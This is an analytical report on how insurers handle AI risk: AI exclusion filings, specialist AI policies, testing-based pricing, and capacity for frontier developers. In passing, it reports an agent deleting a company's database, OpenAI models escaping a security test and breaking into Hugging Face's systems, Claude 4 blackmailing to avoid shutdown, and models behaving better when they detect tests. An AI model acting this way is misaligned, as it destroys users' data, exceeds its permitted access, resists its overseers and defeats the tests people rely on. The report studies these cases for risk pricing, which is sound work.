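An insurer licensed in a US state must usually file new policy wording with the state's regulator. These filings are the main public evidence of how widely insurers have adopted AI exclusions. ISO published its forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later. Rosanes reports that by 31 July 2026 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

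Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that large insurers W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

The headline refers to thousands of policies, but the count behind it is of state filings. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can add 40 records to the count without attaching the form to any policy. "In force" means that the insurer may use the form. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes such forms as tools that underwriters may hold in reserve and apply only to clients they consider risky. According to MoneyGeek, AIG told regulators that it had no plans at the time to use its own exclusion.

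The counts can also miss exclusions because surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, are largely exempt from filing their wording. Some of them were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Regulators have rarely objected. On 23 April 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS. The data company Insuraviews analysed filings from 1 January to 21 April and found that just over 41 percent had been approved and under 1 percent rejected, according to a summary by Big “I”. The two approval rates come from different samples, and many of the filings in the Insuraviews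 sample were probably still pending. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording, poor definitions, attempts to remove the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a client has used up its ordinary cover. A business could therefore keep AI cover in its basic policy but lose it for the large claims that might bankrupt it.

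Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that carry the forms. In April 2026 John Farley of Gallagher told Lerner, in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh called the market restrained, and Kara Higginbotham of Zurich North America thought that changes to policy language were unnecessary in most cases. All three specialise in cyber or professional insurance, so they may have seen less of general liability. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms launched, a co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

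Caps on AI losses are even harder to count. A sublimit is a lower maximum payment for one kind of loss within a policy. Kovrr's *Does cyber insurance cover AI incidents* (2026) says that some insurers set AI sublimits in cyber policies at close to a tenth of the policy's limit. A $10 million policy would then cover up to about $1 million in AI losses. Kovrr sells tools for measuring cyber risk and does not identify the insurers, so the figure shows little about how common such caps are.

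### Silent AI cover and the cyber precedent

Where insurers haven't added an exclusion, most AI cover is still silent, meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, February 2026) describes a Gallagher report based on a global survey of businesses and insurance professionals, which found that most policy wordings did not specifically address AI. One in five insurance respondents said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those losses were fully insured. Insurers were therefore paying for AI losses under policies that never mentioned them, though the survey did not separate misalignment from other causes.

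The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is silent and calls the risk "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The company would benefit if insurers dropped silent cover, because the insurers' clients would need replacement cover.

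Sources disagree about whether professional insurance excludes AI losses. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* describes errors and omissions, cyber and directors' policies as having no AI exclusions, and concludes that insurance already covers most AI losses. But Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers moved towards either express AI cover or absolute exclusions in the year to January 2026. Berkley has written an absolute AI exclusion for several of these lines. Whether such exclusions apply matters to a company like PocketOS, which would rely mainly on errors and omissions cover.

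Insurers have dealt with silent cover before. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the networks of companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez. Some victims had no cyber insurance and claimed under property policies that did not mention malware. Merck sought about $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied because NotPetya was a Russian attack. The New Jersey courts disagreed, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

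In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, required every policy to either exclude or expressly cover losses from a cyber event, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) explains. Lloyd's applied the rule first to damage to policyholders' own property and later to other classes. The rule forced insurers to decide whether they were selling cyber cover, though it did not set a price for the risk. A business that lost this cover could then look for a separate cyber policy.

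Insurers have followed part of this path with AI. The ISO forms let US insurers end silent cover, but they don't have to use them. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are moving towards express AI wording, while US insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

Replacement cover is also less developed for AI than it was for cyber risk. Insurers already sold separate cyber policies when ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies. Rosanes found no equivalent AI product from insurers that file their policies with the states, although specialist insurers offer some policies that expressly cover AI.

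Gallagher expects insurers to wait until claims or lawsuits rise sharply before they change their policy wording generally, as they did with cyber. Insurers would then make the main decision only after the first large loss. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers could change their wording before the next attack. But a fault in a widely used AI model could cause far more claims the first time, and insurers would have to pay them under the old wording.

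### A price signal or a missing price

The exclusions can be read as a crude price signal. Insurers saw more lawsuits, judged that AI claims could exceed what clients would pay in premiums, and began to withdraw cover. Lam's defence of exclusions fits this reading. He argues that an insurer accepts a risk in exchange for a premium, and may refuse a client altogether if it cannot exclude an exposure that the premium doesn't cover. If clients could buy the AI cover back for an extra charge, AI risk would have an explicit price.

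An underwriter at Westfield Specialty told Lerner that he used to ask clients whether and how they used AI, but now asks which models they use, why they chose them and how they check the results. Insuraviews expects insurers to offer two kinds of exclusion: blanket ones, and ones that restore cover for AI use that clients disclose and auditors can check. The second kind could pass both the comparison test and the incentive test, because a careful business could earn better terms.

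So far, the evidence fits better with the view that insurers exclude AI because they can't price the risk. In CSIS's account of an industry assessment, generative AI fails outright on three standard criteria for insurability: the frequency of losses, the largest plausible loss, and information about the client. The premium formula needs loss frequency to calculate expected claims and the largest plausible loss to calculate capital, while the comparison test needs information about the client. PropertyCasualty360 similarly explains the ISO forms by saying that standard general liability products were never written with this exposure in mind, so the exclusions clarify what insurers meant to cover.

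If premiums had included a charge for AI risk, a client that lost the cover should get a discount. Insuraviews' figures cover changes in policy wording but not rate filings, so they cannot show whether this happened. They do show that seven insurers made more than 60 percent of the generative AI filings, and that many used language close to ISO's. The surge may therefore reflect a new template and a few large companies more than dozens of separate judgements about the risk.

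Like the lawsuit totals, the filings contain little information about misalignment. In the lawsuit data that Carrier Management cites, patent claims make up 11.9 percent of cases, copyright claims 11.2 percent, and privacy and related claims 10.2 percent. An insurer worried only about these cases could still attach the broadest exclusion form. But AIG, Great American and Berkley, which were among the first insurers to file, warned that chatbots and agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

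Both interpretations may overstate the forms' importance, since insurers don't have to use them and clients can resist them. Haynes Boone, which advises policyholders, says an AI exclusion may be negotiable. McMullin thinks competition will discourage some insurers from using broad exclusions, because so many businesses now use AI that a policy without AI cover would be harder to sell. She suggests that others may keep covering the risk for an additional premium.

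Negotiation puts a price on AI risk only if the insurer charges for removing the exclusion. A large hotel chain might get CG 40 47 removed at no extra premium because it is large and several insurers want its business, while a small contractor with a safer system accepts the exclusion at renewal. With no mention of AI in the chain's policy, its insurer would again be providing silent cover, this time knowing about the risk but still collecting no premium for it.

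## Insurance policies written for AI failures

Many insurers are excluding AI from their standard policies, but a few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover it. The buyers are mostly businesses that use AI or sell products built on it, while frontier developers need far larger cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 of these products and endorsements from public material, and finds that insurers tend to specialise in one kind of failure, such as false output, falling accuracy, copyright claims or the actions of autonomous agents.

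### What triggers payment

The German reinsurer Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Its product, aiSure, resembles a warranty. A company that sells a fraud detector can promise its customers a level of performance, and if the model falls short, Munich Re pays for the customers' losses. A business can also insure a model it runs itself, such as one a bank uses to value homes. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its AI cover can pay without anyone being legally liable. Another version covers lawsuits, such as those over biased hiring decisions.

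Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells AI vendors a version of aiSure with limits of up to 15 million euros or dollars, as Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, but not after a cyberattack or an outage, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

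An accuracy target suits a model that does one task and can be marked right or wrong each time, but it suits agents less well. An agent that completes 9,999 of 10,000 tasks correctly and deletes the company's database during the other one is 99.99 percent accurate, so it could meet its target and still cause a disastrous loss. Munich Re describes this insurance as suited to frequent, small losses.

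Armilla, a Canadian company, sells liability insurance as a Lloyd's coverholder, which means that underwriters at Lloyd's authorise it to issue policies on their behalf. The losses Armilla (2026) lists include customers' financial losses from false output, damage to other people's property, and "AI agent failures" such as incorrect decisions and improper use of tools. If rental firms sued PocketOS over its deleted database, their claims would fit this description well. PocketOS's own recovery costs would not, because liability insurance doesn't pay for the policyholder's own losses.

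The deletion might also count as a failed technology service, which a different policy covers. To avoid disputes over which policy applies, Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer launched a package in February 2026 that sets in advance how losses are divided. Armilla says Chaucer's part pays first for security breaches, business interruption and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers liability that the AI itself causes.

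The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, sells insurance for AI agents alongside a safety standard called AIUC-1. Its first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. Leung and colleagues judged that AIUC's public materials claim cover for 44 of the 55 AI threats they studied, more than any other product. They warn that such counts reflect marketing, and that the contracts, which are rarely public, would probably cover fewer threats.

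Exclusions could remove much of the cover for misalignment. Trout and colleagues, in a report led by AIUC, advise insurers to exclude correlated risks that they cannot yet insure, such as failures of upstream model providers. If such an exclusion were worded broadly, an insurer could argue that the PocketOS deletion was a failure of Anthropic's model and refuse to pay. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the losses that many policyholders would suffer at once if a shared model failed.

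Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, began insuring businesses in January 2026 against claims that their generative AI has caused harm. Its policy is claims-made, according to Big "I", which generally means it covers claims made while the policy is in force. A business that lets such a policy lapse can therefore lose cover for something its AI has already done. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

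The table compares the four products that are more established. The names of the insurers for Armilla and Testudo come from Armilla and Atrium, and AIUC's limit comes from Leung and colleagues.

| Product | Main buyers | Largest published limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | AI vendors, and businesses that run their own models | 15 million euros or dollars (Mosaic version) | Munich Re, with Mosaic as a partner |
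| Armilla | AI vendors and businesses that use AI | $25 million | Lloyd's underwriters including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex |
| AIUC | Companies that sell or use AI agents | $50 million | Established insurers |
| Testudo | Businesses that use generative AI | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

None of these companies appears to publish its premiums or claims record, so outsiders cannot check whether its prices match its losses. Figures for the whole market are mostly forecasts and surveys. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that AI insurance premiums could reach about $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, less than a third of the roughly $15 billion Munich Re estimated for cyber insurance in 2024. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, in which more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover for generative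 AI and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells risk evidence to underwriters, says most companies have not bought AI policies (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

### From a test to a premium

AIUC has published the most detail about how it checks a client. It describes the process in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC first defines the system. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because an agent's risk also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the data it can reach.

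Auditors accredited under AIUC-1 then check the company's controls, such as limits on the agent's access and plans for handling a failure. AIUC runs technical tests of the agent. The standard calls for tests at least every three months, covering harmful or off-topic output, hallucinations, unauthorised use of tools, and attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. AIUC reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

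AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company restricts the agent to approved payment tools and caps the size or number of transactions. Testers try to make the agent exceed its authority, then report the pass mark, any failures, the fixes, the retest results, and the remaining risk.

AIUC has not explained exactly how these results become a premium, but Trout and colleagues propose a method. The insurer estimates the expected loss from test scores and data on how much the client uses the agent. It adjusts this for the system's design, its safeguards and the client's industry, then adds a charge for correlated losses. An insurer can also refuse to cover a client with weak results, since the same report suggests that insurers could require compliance with a standard.

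Suppose the refund agent pays an unauthorised refund in 5 of 10,000 realistic test tasks, at an average cost of $200. If the agent handles 200,000 tasks a year, the insurer should expect 100 such refunds, costing $20,000. A cap that halves the average cost would reduce the expected loss to $10,000. With the cap in place, a safer model that failed in 2 of 10,000 tasks would reduce it to $4,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes the same approach, using records of an agent's behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure to estimate losses for pricing an insurance contract.

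The method works much less well for rare disasters. If the agent never deletes a database in the 10,000 test tasks, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 200,000 tasks a year, that could still mean as many as 60 deletions. To be equally confident that the agent would average less than one deletion a year, the insurer would need about 600,000 tests without a failure. The insurer could assume a lower rate based on experience with similar agents, but little such experience exists.

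Munich Re relies more on the model's own history. It first examines how the company built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short, and the premium depends on the model's quality and stability. Past performance is a firmer basis for pricing when it covers thousands of decisions similar to the future ones, but it helps less when a company replaces its model or gives an agent new powers.

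Once the policy begins, AIUC-1 requires companies to keep logs of what the agent does, repeat the tests and be reassessed every year. Companies must also decide which changes, such as switching models or removing a safeguard, need formal approval. AIUC recommends relying on records of actions more than on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what it did. Trout and colleagues expect that cloud companies and model developers will eventually give insurers usage data directly, making it cheaper to monitor clients.

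### Whether the tests measure misalignment

The AIUC-1 standard tests for some of the behaviour that misalignment produces. Testers check whether an agent takes unauthorised actions or reaches restricted information, as the PocketOS agent did. The tests for harmful output also cover deception. But none of its requirements mentions reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, or scheming, in which it secretly pursues its own goals. Trout and colleagues list both as typical alignment failures.

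The checks on the underlying model are even narrower. A company must investigate its model supplier's data handling, security and legal compliance, but not whether the model is aligned. The standard's requirements on wider harm to society concern people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and the main evidence for meeting them is the model developer's own test results. Human approval for sensitive actions, which might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, is optional.

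An insurer doesn't necessarily need to know why an agent misbehaves, provided that the agent misbehaves as often in testing as in use. Misalignment can make those rates differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an insurer relying on the results would charge its owner too little for the risk, and more frequent testing of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

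Developers' own alignment tests are another source of evidence. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail when faced with shutdown. Zhu considers such results useful for identifying how losses might happen, but not a substitute for claims data. An underwriter can't easily estimate the number of claims per year from how often a model resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

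It is also unclear whether a business pays less for insurance if it picks a safer model. Munich Re's premiums vary with performance, and Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that its prices were meant to reflect a system's safety. But no insurer appears to have published different rates for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If AIUC did, it could have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is one of its investors.

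The premium may depend less on which model a business chooses than on what the business lets it do. Zhu treats autonomy as a basic factor in pricing, because a model that drafts text under supervision is much less risky than the same model with control of a payment system. Pricing autonomy gives the business a reason to restrict its agents, but puts only weak pressure on the developer to make its models safer. In the refund example without the cap, switching to the safer model cuts the expected loss by $12,000 a year. If that model costs $50,000 more to run, the business has no financial reason to switch unless the premium also reflects larger, rarer losses.

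### Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars argue that insurers could make AI safer by acting as private regulators. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can inspect clients, reward precautions with lower premiums and refuse to cover dangerous practices. The law professor Anat Lior applied this argument to AI in *Insuring AI* (2022). An insurer can also change its terms at the next renewal, without waiting the years a government regulator may need to pass a rule.

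Insurers paid for safety inspections and research on earlier technologies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and spent much of its premium income on this work. The company, now owned by Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026. In 1894, fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which researched fire hazards and certified electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues say that its certification mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and that governments later wrote the mark into law.

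These cases don't show that insurance alone made people safer. Trout and colleagues report that workplace injury rates in the United States fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but this followed laws that clarified employers' liability and made workers' compensation insurance compulsory. Boilers and wiring were also easier to certify than AI systems, because an inspector could measure the thickness of a boiler's walls and the boiler didn't behave differently when inspected.

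Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. Insurers did push clients towards better security, but only after several years of paying for losses from weak security. Sasha Romanosky, a co-author of the AIUC-led report, and colleagues examined more than 100 US cyber policies in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019). Many insurers charged a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted premiums for a client's security controls. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised their prices and many began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity.

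AI insurers can't simply copy the security controls that cyber insurers require. Hinton reports that Kenneally studied 357 AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have prevented or much reduced the harm in 329 of them (92 percent). Multi-factor authentication, for example, can confirm who gave an agent access to a database, but not whether the agent should delete it. Kenneally's sample covers many kinds of AI harm, so the 92 percent figure is not an estimate for misalignment alone.

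With little loss data, insurers can't easily tell which precautions deserve a discount. Zhu replies that cyber insurers also started without much claims history, and used scenarios and assessments of each client's exposure until they had more. An insurer can set a price this way, but can't tell whether it was right until claims come in.

The technology may change before a policy comes up for renewal. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent could be handling tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Quarterly tests would help the insurer notice the change, but the insurer would also need the right to adjust the premium or restrict the agent before renewal.

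Insurers also have few ways to check what clients tell them. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, but the gap suggests underwriters may be too trusting. Checking the model itself is harder, because a business that rents a model usually can't show its insurer the model's internal workings or training records.

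Trout and colleagues argue that insurers make better judges than ordinary auditors because insurers pay when they are wrong. AIUC runs tests, issues certificates and arranges insurance, but established insurers would pay the claims if it certified an unsafe agent, though they could later withdraw their backing. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

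Even an insurer that knows how to prevent losses may not want to pay for the research. Competitors can copy its findings, and clients may resent its demands or blame it for bad advice. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout accepts that these obstacles often deter insurers, but argues that they don't apply to catastrophic risks. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover losses that large, so they would no longer compete and could share the cost of research. Trout later proposed compulsory insurance for frontier developers, partly to create such a pool. The policies now on sale have limits of $50 million or less and come from competing companies, so the obstacles still apply to them.

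## Insuring frontier developers against very large losses

Specialist AI policies pay $50 million at most, which would be too little for a frontier developer facing dozens of wrongful death suits and several copyright cases. To get more, a developer has to combine cover from many insurers. The largest reported amount for such a company is $300 million.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for model providers.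 CSIS was still relying on the $300 million figure in September 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its insurance limits.

Misalignment is not the main cause of the shortfall. Insurance Journal (2025) gave copyright suits as examples of the multibillion-dollar claims, and OpenAI would lack cover for those even if its models had always behaved as intended.

OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle claims. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was weighing a form of self-insurance that would draw on about $60 billion it had raised. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic was already putting its own money towards its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. Sellers also notes that Anthropic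 has given uncapped indemnities. CSIS explains that developers typically indemnify customers against intellectual property claims but not against injuries or the actions of autonomous agents, so Anthropic's indemnities probably add more to its copyright risk than to its misalignment risk.

Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, given the possible scale of harm, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, might have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig,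 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about every danger they can think of, and Anthropic's statement covers misuse as well as misalignment. But at least one insurer took it seriously, as Liberty's cyber chief called it "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

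Anthropic can pay for large losses without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay the copyright settlement 87 times. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a large payout would compete with spending the company has already promised.

Even when a developer has insurance, its insurers may not pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, according to CSIS. Liability policies generally cover accidents, but the complaints concerned how Meta designed its products. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots also challenge product design, which may improve their chances in court but give the developer's insurers a reason not to pay.

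A runaway agent looks more like an accident, but the wording of a policy can still exclude it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that security chiefs were advised after the incident to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences. The request was not a legal claim, but the amount is a third of OpenAI's reported insurance limit.

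### How insurers divide a large loss

Insurers rarely cover a very large risk alone. They divide the possible loss into layers, and each insurer pays only for its own. The policyholder pays the first part of the loss, called the retention. A primary insurer pays next, and excess insurers pay once the loss has used up the layers below theirs. The table shows a hypothetical developer's programme that covers losses up to $300 million.

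| Who pays | Part of the loss | If the loss is $180 million | If the loss is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (retention) | First $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Primary insurer | $25 million to $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| First excess insurer | $50 million to $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Second excess insurers | $100 million to $300 million | $80 million | $200 million |
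| Developer (uninsured) | Above $300 million | Nothing | $1.7 billion |

To price a layer that runs from a to b, an insurer needs the chance that the loss L exceeds each amount x in between:

expected payment = ∫ₐᵇ P(L > x) dx.

Suppose the chance that the loss exceeds a given amount is 2 percent a year at $100 million and falls steadily to 1 percent at $300 million. The average chance across the top layer is 1.5 percent, so the expected payment is 1.5 percent of $200 million, or $3 million a year. If the insurers hold enough capital to pay the whole $200 million, and investors want an 8 percent return on it, the capital costs nearly $16 million a year. The premium is then about $19 million before expenses, more than six times the expected payment. A developer that thinks its risk is lower than 1.5 percent will see the premium as an even larger multiple of the expected payment.

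Reinsurance can lower the price of this insurance. A reinsurer covers many risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, so the same capital can back several of them. Faults in AI models are unrelated to natural disasters, so covering them should help a reinsurer diversify. But the same fault could also lead to claims from thousands of businesses that use the model, under policies that often don't mention AI. A reinsurer that covers the developer may find that it has also covered many of these businesses' losses from the same event.

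CSIS compares this danger to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the outage would cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but a flaw in a model's behaviour might take much longer to find.

A developer can also set up a captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner or related businesses. Risk & Insurance's *How to Stabilize the Insurance Markets* explains that large companies often use captives for risks that outside insurers will not take. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored the idea, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s.

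Unless it buys reinsurance, a captive only sets aside the developer's own money. If OpenAI paid $200 million a year into a captive and lost a $2 billion case after two years, the captive would have about $400 million and OpenAI would have to pay the rest. Self-insurance keeps the developer's incentive to be careful, because the developer bears the loss. But no outsider has to agree to the premium, so the premium is weak evidence of the risk.

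### The limits compared with the largest disasters

Insurers have paid for losses far larger than $300 million. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Hartwig expected them to cost insurers at least $40 billion (Hartwig 2021, a repost of the original Insurance Information Institute paper). Hurricane Katrina in 2005 cost insurers about $100 billion in today's prices. Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024, so a loss the size of Katrina would use up about a seventh of it if reinsurers bore the whole loss.

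Reinsurers have much less capacity for a single kind of risk than these totals suggest, because they need the same capital for storms, earthquakes and everything else they cover. They also spread the losses from disasters such as Katrina across more than a million policies, while a developer needs one very large limit.

Offshore oil is a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, Congress considered requiring oil companies to show that they could pay for $10 billion of damage. ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig speaks to congressional panel* reports testimony that a company could usually buy only about $1 billion of liability cover, or up to $1.5 billion in some circumstances. According to the same testimony, the global energy insurance market collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums, so one $10 billion claim would have used up more than three years of premiums. BP,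 which largely insured itself, paid more than $60 billion for the spill. Deloitte's forecast of $4.7 billion in AI premiums by 2032 suggests that insurers would also struggle to offer one developer $10 billion of cover.

The September 11 attacks also show how badly past losses can mislead insurers. The Federalist Society's *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?* puts insured losses from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing at $510 million. The 2001 attacks cost about 80 times as much. Hartwig notes that insurers had collected no premium for this risk because their policies covered terrorism without mentioning it, much as many policies now cover AI.

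For a bigger disaster, the whole industry's capacity matters. The economists David Cummins, Neil Doherty and Anita Lo estimated in *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* (2002) that US property and liability insurers could fund a $100 billion loss, though many would fail as a result. Their measure counts only what insurers would pay after a loss of a given size, so it excludes the capital of insurers with no policies in the affected area. The industry has grown a lot since then, but a $1 trillion AI catastrophe would still exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers. Anthropic's warning about the whole industry is therefore plausible for an extreme disaster, and its warning about a single insurer already holds for losses of a few billion dollars.

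### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Private insurers would set the price, and would lose money if they set it too low. But a law can't increase how much cover insurers are able to offer. If it required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, developers would have to stop work or legislators would have to lower the requirement.

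The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay for part of the damage from a reactor accident because private insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress later replaced most of this promise with a pool funded by the industry. Operators now buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress has promised to act if the damage is greater but has not committed a particular sum.

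Private insurers price the first $500 million using factors such as each plant's design, location and safety record. But the pool's maximum payment per reactor is the same for careful and careless operators. The pool gives operators a different reason to care about safety, since each pays for the others' accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance.

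Trout drew on this model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He would make developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to insure that liability. Victims would claim only against the developer, which would avoid disputes over how to divide the blame between the developer and its customers. With no past catastrophes to study, insurers would have to price the risk by modelling the steps that could lead to one.

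CSIS cites a version from the AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private retention followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose five developers share a $20 billion pool equally, and one of them causes a $20.5 billion loss. That developer pays the first $500 million and a fifth of the rest, for a total of $4.5 billion, and the other four pay $4 billion each. Without the pool, the developer at fault would owe the full $20.5 billion. The pool therefore removes more than three-quarters of that developer's financial reason to prevent the accident, unless it charges riskier members more or its members can hold one another to safe practices.

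Members might be willing to try, because a rival's mistake could cost them $4 billion. But frontier developers compete for customers and would be reluctant to show rivals how they train their models, whereas nuclear operators in different regions mostly don't compete and can share safety information fairly freely. A pool of five members would also be weak, because if the accident destroyed demand for AI, all the companies that had to pay would be in trouble at once.

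Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, points to another difference. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known locations, and an accident at one causes a single local disaster. A faulty model could harm thousands of businesses across every industry, which makes it harder to decide when the pool should pay and how much each company should bear.

### A government insurer that charges for risk

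If no private insurer or pool can cover a catastrophe, the government could act as insurer of last resort. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed a compulsory scheme in which the government covers developers' liability for these losses and charges each developer a fee based on its risk. The simplest version of the fee F is the probability p of a disaster multiplied by the harm H:

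F = p × H.

The $100 billion firm with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pay a fee of $10 billion a year. A $3 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would cut the fee by $5 billion, so the firm would gain by paying for it. Under liability alone, the same precaution would reduce the firm's expected loss by only $500 million, because the firm cannot lose more than the $100 billion it owns. A government fee could therefore encourage more care than ordinary liability does, even though the government would pay for the disaster.

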